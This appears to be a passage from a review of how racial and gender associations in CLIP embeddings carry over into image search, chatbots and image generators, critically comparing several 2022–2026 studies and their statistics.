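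Researchers could adapt the method from *CLIP the Bias* to test the caption explanation. They would remove captions that name race until the remaining captions named it equally often for every group. At the rates found in COCO, they would remove 17 of every 18 captions that name a Black person's race, or only about 0.5% of all captions for Black people. In an ideal model, this would hardly change the unmarked rates. If the rates did change, naming habits would have an effect beyond that of group size. Researchers could also train a second set of models on data with equal numbers of people from each group and the caption wording unchanged.

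### Is a copy of people's habits a bias?

If CLIP leaves White people's race unnamed because writers do, it arguably just reflects accurately how people describe pictures. Van Miltenburg considers captions like those in Flickr30K biased but doesn't argue for removing the bias, since the result might represent real human descriptions less well. Information about people's habits can also help a system interpret what they write. If most people who write "baseball player" mean a man, a program can use that pattern to better identify the person they are describing.

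Van Miltenburg uses "linguistic bias" to mean a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social category of the person described. By this definition, captions that mention race more often for some groups than for others are biased, whatever the writer's motives, and so is a model that reproduces them perfectly.

When CLIP copies an association from captions, the copy can also have effects that the captions didn't. Suppose a photo library holds 1,000 portraits of White people and 1,000 of Black people, and a program tags each one with either "person" or the matching race label, whichever CLIP scores higher. At the rates that Hausladen and colleagues found for computer-generated faces, about 512 White people and 10 Black people would be tagged "person". Anyone who then filtered the library by that tag would get a collection that is 98% White without having asked for White people.

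This example also casts doubt on the claim that the copy is accurate. COCO's writers named the race of about one Black person in 185, but the program, which always chooses the higher score, would do so for 99 in 100. Other systems err in the opposite direction. Of the six captioning models that Zhao and colleagues trained on COCO, five never named anyone's race. The sixth used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, and for 10 of these no human writer had used any. How closely a system reproduces people's habits therefore depends on both what it learned and how it turns scores into words.

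Otterbacher and colleagues accept that people describe each other differently and think this is often useful, but they warn that it can become unfair when a system does it automatically. They judge fairness by whether describers take the same approach to every group. A system could meet that standard by naming everyone's race or nobody's, but these would serve users differently. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which blind people and people with low vision wanted descriptions to include race in some contexts, so a system that never named race would omit information these users sometimes want. In *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg and colleagues call for guidelines on which labels to use in which situations.

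## Do the associations reach systems built on these embeddings?

The associations directly reach image search and zero-shot labelling, which use CLIP's similarity scores as they are. Chatbots and most image generators use only one of CLIP's two encoders and add other trained parts, and the evidence that the associations reach them is much weaker. Two studies from 2025 tested whether the associations carry over and seem to disagree, mainly because they measured different things. Commercial image generators mostly draw White people when asked for "a person", but this doesn't show whether CLIP is the cause.

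### Four routes from an embedding to a product

| Product | Part of CLIP it uses | What else shapes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | Both encoders | The pictures in the collection |
| Zero-shot labelling | Both encoders | The list of labels |
| Image generator | Usually the text encoder | The generator's own training pictures and captions, other text encoders, later tuning |
| Chatbot | The image encoder | A connecting network, the language model, later tuning |

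Image search ranks pictures by how well they match a text, while zero-shot labelling ranks possible labels for a picture. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and its main network receives the text encoder's output for the prompt at every step. In a chatbot, the image encoder processes the user's photograph, and a small network converts the result into a form that the language model can process alongside words.

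The person-label test compares a face with several texts, so it needs both encoders. A typical generator never makes that comparison. It learns what to draw for "a person" from its own captioned pictures. If most of the people in pictures whose captions don't mention race are White, it will learn to draw White people even if its text encoder has no racial associations. The CLIP-guided generator in the 2022 study of American identity used both encoders, because CLIP scored every picture against the text.

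### Search and labelling

Kshitish Ghate, who led the audit of 131 CLIP models, also led a study of how associations carry over into search results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP ViT-B/32, the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2. One of their eight experiments went as follows:

1. Take 1,000 faces of Black women, made by blending pairs of portraits of Black women from the Chicago Face Database.
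2. Score each face on the single-target association test, with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.
3. Find the 500 words closest to the face in a list of about 20,000 that people had rated for pleasantness, and average their ratings.
4. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the averages across the 1,000 faces, using only their rank order (Spearman's ρ).

The researchers repeated this for Black men and for Asian and White women and men. Other experiments used written group names to retrieve pictures, or measured which groups the model retrieved for pleasant and unpleasant material. The average ρ across 114 analyses was .83, but 42 of those analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. In the four experiments that tested bias, the averages were between .78 and .91.

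These correlations are high partly because both measures come from the similarities between the same faces and words in the same space. The study argues that the link isn't trivial, because its strength varies between groups, but acknowledges that its design doesn't fully establish causation.

The correlations also don't measure the gap between groups, because the researchers calculated them within each group. Suppose the words retrieved for three White women have average ratings of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and those for three Black women have averages of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the association scores rank the women in each group in the same order as the ratings do, ρ is 1 for both groups. It would still be 1 if each Black woman's average were 0.30 higher, which would eliminate the gap.

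The association scores differ between groups. On a scale where 0 is the average, Black women scored −1.43 and Black men −1.31, the closest to unpleasant material. White men scored .44, White women .45, and Asian women 1.21. This order matches the 2022 study of blended faces.

The variation in ρ between groups is harder to explain. When BLIP-2 retrieved faces for written group names, ρ was .86 for Black women and only .53 for White women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that markedness is the reason. If captions call a White woman just "a woman", the model may learn the phrase "White woman" poorly. But a poorly learned phrase should give a low ρ in both tests, and when BLIP-2 retrieved pleasant or unpleasant pictures for the same kind of text, ρ was .86 for White women, .53 for Black men and .51 for Asian men. Ghate and colleagues attribute the two low values to how rarely books mention "Black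 men" and "Asian men". They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and both rest on word counts from books rather than captions.

The study also concludes that larger models pass on more bias. For White women, ρ in the experiment described above was .78 with ViT-B/32 and .88 with the larger ViT-L/14. This compares only two checkpoints, and ρ measures how consistent the link is, not how large the bias is.

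### What happens when a language model is added

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, asked whether a more biased CLIP makes a more biased chatbot. They began with 29 CLIP models that differed in design, amount of training data and length of training. Their measures included how often a model ranked the right caption for a picture among its top five choices, and how much this rate differed between groups. They also measured how far the make-up of the top 1,000 faces for a description such as "a smart person" differed from that of the whole collection.

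Before attaching anything, they checked whether a model's bias is the same everywhere in its embedding space. They took 4,614 web pictures of people, sorted them into clusters in each model's space, and kept five groups of at least 100 pictures that the models agreed on. The groups were watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. The table shows how well the models' bias rankings on the whole collection match their rankings within each group.

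| Group of pictures | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | .59 | .56 |
| Music | .29 | .15 |
| Walking | .16 | .23 |
| Sports | −.01 | −.08 |
| Guitars | −.12 | – |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs are significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since a group of pictures can contain few people with darker skin. Even so, the inconsistency is a good reason not to judge a model more or less biased from one set of photographs.

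For the second part, the researchers chose ten models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network between them, using the same data each time. They then measured how much the ten systems' performance at answering questions and captioning pictures differed by gender and skin tone. Across all combinations of measures, there were 28 correlations between the models' bias before they were connected to Phi-3 and the bias of the resulting systems. The strongest was .61 (p = .06), and none was significant.

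With ten models, a correlation has to reach about .65 to be significant. A study this small would miss a true correlation of .5 roughly two times in three, so it can rule out a very strong link but not a moderate one. But there is little sign of a moderate link either, because the highest of 28 correlations would often reach .61 by chance.

Ramos and colleagues think the link disappears because every CLIP model has to adapt to the same language model, which makes the resulting systems alike. To test this, they listed the similarities between all pairs of pictures in each model, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of models. The average was .940 before the CLIP models were connected to the language model and .994 afterward.

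That is weaker support than it looks, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists with an average of .50 and a standard deviation of .13 would have a cosine similarity of about .94. It would be .994 if the average rose to .90 and the standard deviation fell to .07, which could happen just because the connecting network makes all pictures look more alike. An ordinary correlation would avoid this problem.

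Even if the systems do converge, they may all end up with the same bias. The study compares models with each other, so it can't detect an association that all ten share. Its conclusion that CLIP's original bias is "largely irrelevant" to the finished system is therefore too strong. It found only that differences between CLIP models didn't reliably predict differences between the systems built on them.

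### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 29 alone, 10 with a language model |
| What they compare | Items within one model | Whole models |
| Embeddings | Used unchanged | Passed through a trained network to a language model |
| Correlation | .83 on average | .61 at most, none significant |

Both sets of results can be true. Within one model, a face that lies close to unpleasant words will retrieve unpleasant words, but ranking ten models by bias may not predict which of them makes the fairest chatbot. Ramos and colleagues make much the same distinction, noting that the other study didn't alter the embedding space. Their conclusion then lists that study among those that struggled to find a correlation, which must be a mistake. The two studies also agree that results depend heavily on which people and pictures a researcher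 tests.

The first account implies that developers who use CLIP for search can learn a lot from testing the embeddings for bias, while the second implies that developers of a chatbot have to test the chatbot itself. Neither study tested whether a system leaves the race of White people unnamed. BLIP's captions did follow that pattern, but BLIP was trained to match images with text and to write captions at the same time, so its captions don't isolate the effect of the image encoder.

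Other attempts to find the source of a chatbot's bias also give mixed results. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared the choices Meta's Llama 3.2 made with and without pictures. Adding pictures made it choose British, Scottish and other European people more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. This suggests that the image encoder contributes to the bias, although a picture also adds details that a written description leaves out.

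By contrast, *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) concluded that the encoder was an unlikely source of bias in a model that both reads and generates images, because a simple classifier could tell demographic groups apart using the encoder's embeddings. That inference is doubtful, because CLIP's embeddings also separate White faces from others well, yet CLIP mislabels many White faces when it has to choose between texts.

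*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) retrained one encoder at a time to remove gender bias. Retraining the image encoder worked best in CLIP, while retraining the text side almost closed the gap in Google's PaliGemma 2. If racial bias behaves like gender bias, its source may also differ between systems.

### The text encoder in an image generator

Changing an image generator's text encoder can change the racial mix of the people it draws. *LightFair* (2025) retuned only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, then generated portraits of people in various occupations. The paper's racial bias score, which is 0 if White, Black and Asian people appear equally often, fell from .54 to .18 in version 1.5 and from .63 to .40 in version 2.1.

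For each of 80 occupations, the same study measured whether the text embedding lay closer to pictures of men or of women, and by how much. Occupations with a larger difference also had a larger gender imbalance in the generated pictures. The generator's main network increased the imbalance already in the text embeddings. *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports a similar link between CLIP's gender associations for 16 occupations and the gender of the people in generated videos.

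Newer image generators often combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained only on text. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) edited only the CLIP embedding in one of these generators, FLUX.1-dev, and this changed the race and gender of the people in its images.

These experiments show that intervening on the text encoder is effective, but not that the bias started there. Adding the word "Black" to a prompt also changes whom the generator draws, whatever caused its default. Likewise, a retuned encoder could cancel out a bias that the main network had learned from its own training pictures. A better test would be to train two generators on the same pictures, one with CLIP's text encoder and one with a text encoder that was never trained on captions.

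### What generators draw for "a person"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now an old model. They generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. The first prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and others added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. They compared the pictures for "a person" with those for each other prompt by averaging the cosine similarity of CLIP's image embeddings over all 2,500 pairs for each comparison.

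| Pictures compared with "a person" | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Person from the USA | .77 |
| Person from Europe | .71 |
| Person from North America | .68 |
| Man | .64 |
| Woman | .59 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | .41 |
| Person from Ethiopia | .34 |
| Person from Papua New Guinea | .31 |

The differences by place are large, and the researchers confirmed by eye that the pictures for "a person" showed light-skinned people. The evidence for "man" is weaker, since men lead women by only .05.

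The main weakness is that the scores come from CLIP itself. If CLIP's image encoder places some groups unusually far apart, the scores will reflect that as well as differences in the generated images. Ghosh and Caliskan discuss this and defend their choice by pointing out that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP embeddings. But the generator uses a text encoder, not the image encoder used for the comparison. Stability AI had also replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from OpenCLIP in version 2. Their stronger defence is that human judgments of similarity agreed closely with the scores.

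*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two commercial generators in early 2026, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. It used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". It collected 400 pictures per prompt from each model, 3,200 in all, and used face-analysis software rather than CLIP to estimate race and gender.

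| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White, all prompts | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black, all prompts | 0% | 2.4% |
| Women, all prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Both models drew almost only White people, but they had opposite defaults for gender. GPT Image 1.5 reversed its default when the prompt changed from "a human being" to "someone". These products therefore don't consistently draw a man as the default person.

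The skin-tone results complicate the figures for race. The study corrected for lighting, measured skin colour and placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). For the prompt "a person", 94% of the faces from GPT Image 1.5 were type I or II, compared with 28% of those from Gemini. More than half of Gemini's faces were type III and 17.5% were type IV. On the ten-point Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, the averages were 3.5 for GPT Image 1.5 and 5.1 for Gemini.

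The software classed 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures as White, although many had medium skin tones. Some might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human observer, in which case that figure is too high. The study suggests another explanation, that blush and warm make-up on the many women made their skin measure darker. Asking people to label a sample of the pictures would help decide between the two.

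Neither result is evidence about CLIP, because Google and OpenAI haven't disclosed which text encoders these generators use, and the study treats both generators as black boxes. Even in a generator that contains no part of CLIP, a mostly White default could come from the training pictures, from captions that leave White people's race unnamed, or from later tuning.

Generators that do contain CLIP can differ in the direction of their racial skew. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* prompted three models for images of people with a given job, home town or surname, and compared the results with US census figures. Flux Schnell drew too many White people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few. Both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as one of their text encoders, so that encoder can't determine the direction of the skew. The prompts differ from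 "a person", and the audit relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify race, but neither easily explains why the two models skew in opposite directions.

### Which current systems use CLIP?

The use of CLIP is most clearly documented for image generators that anyone can download. Replicate's pages for *stable diffusion 3.5 large* and *stable diffusion 3.5 large turbo* list the same three text encoders, two CLIP models and T5. A copy of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 files on Hugging Face identifies the CLIP models as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a much larger one trained on LAION-2B. FLUX.1-dev uses the same OpenAI checkpoint. None of these generators uses ViT-B/32, the checkpoint used in all three founding studies.

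Newer image generators are moving away from CLIP. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 uses a version of the language model Mistral Small as its text encoder. The company released FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), but the announcement doesn't name the model's text encoder.

The open chatbot LLaVA-1.5 processes images with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14@336px. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found units linked to race in both the original encoder and LLaVA's. Developers of newer open models often choose SigLIP 2, Google's CLIP-style encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison from October, versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places.

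A chatbot can also work without a CLIP-style encoder. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) replaced SigLIP 2 and a separate speech encoder with a single encoder that began as a text-only language model. Its average score on six general tests was within 0.4 points of the original pair's, and it was much better at reading text in pictures. An encoder like this isn't trained to match whole pictures with whole captions, so the findings about CLIP can't be assumed to apply to it. But it still learns from pictures paired with text, and could pick up the same associations from what people write.
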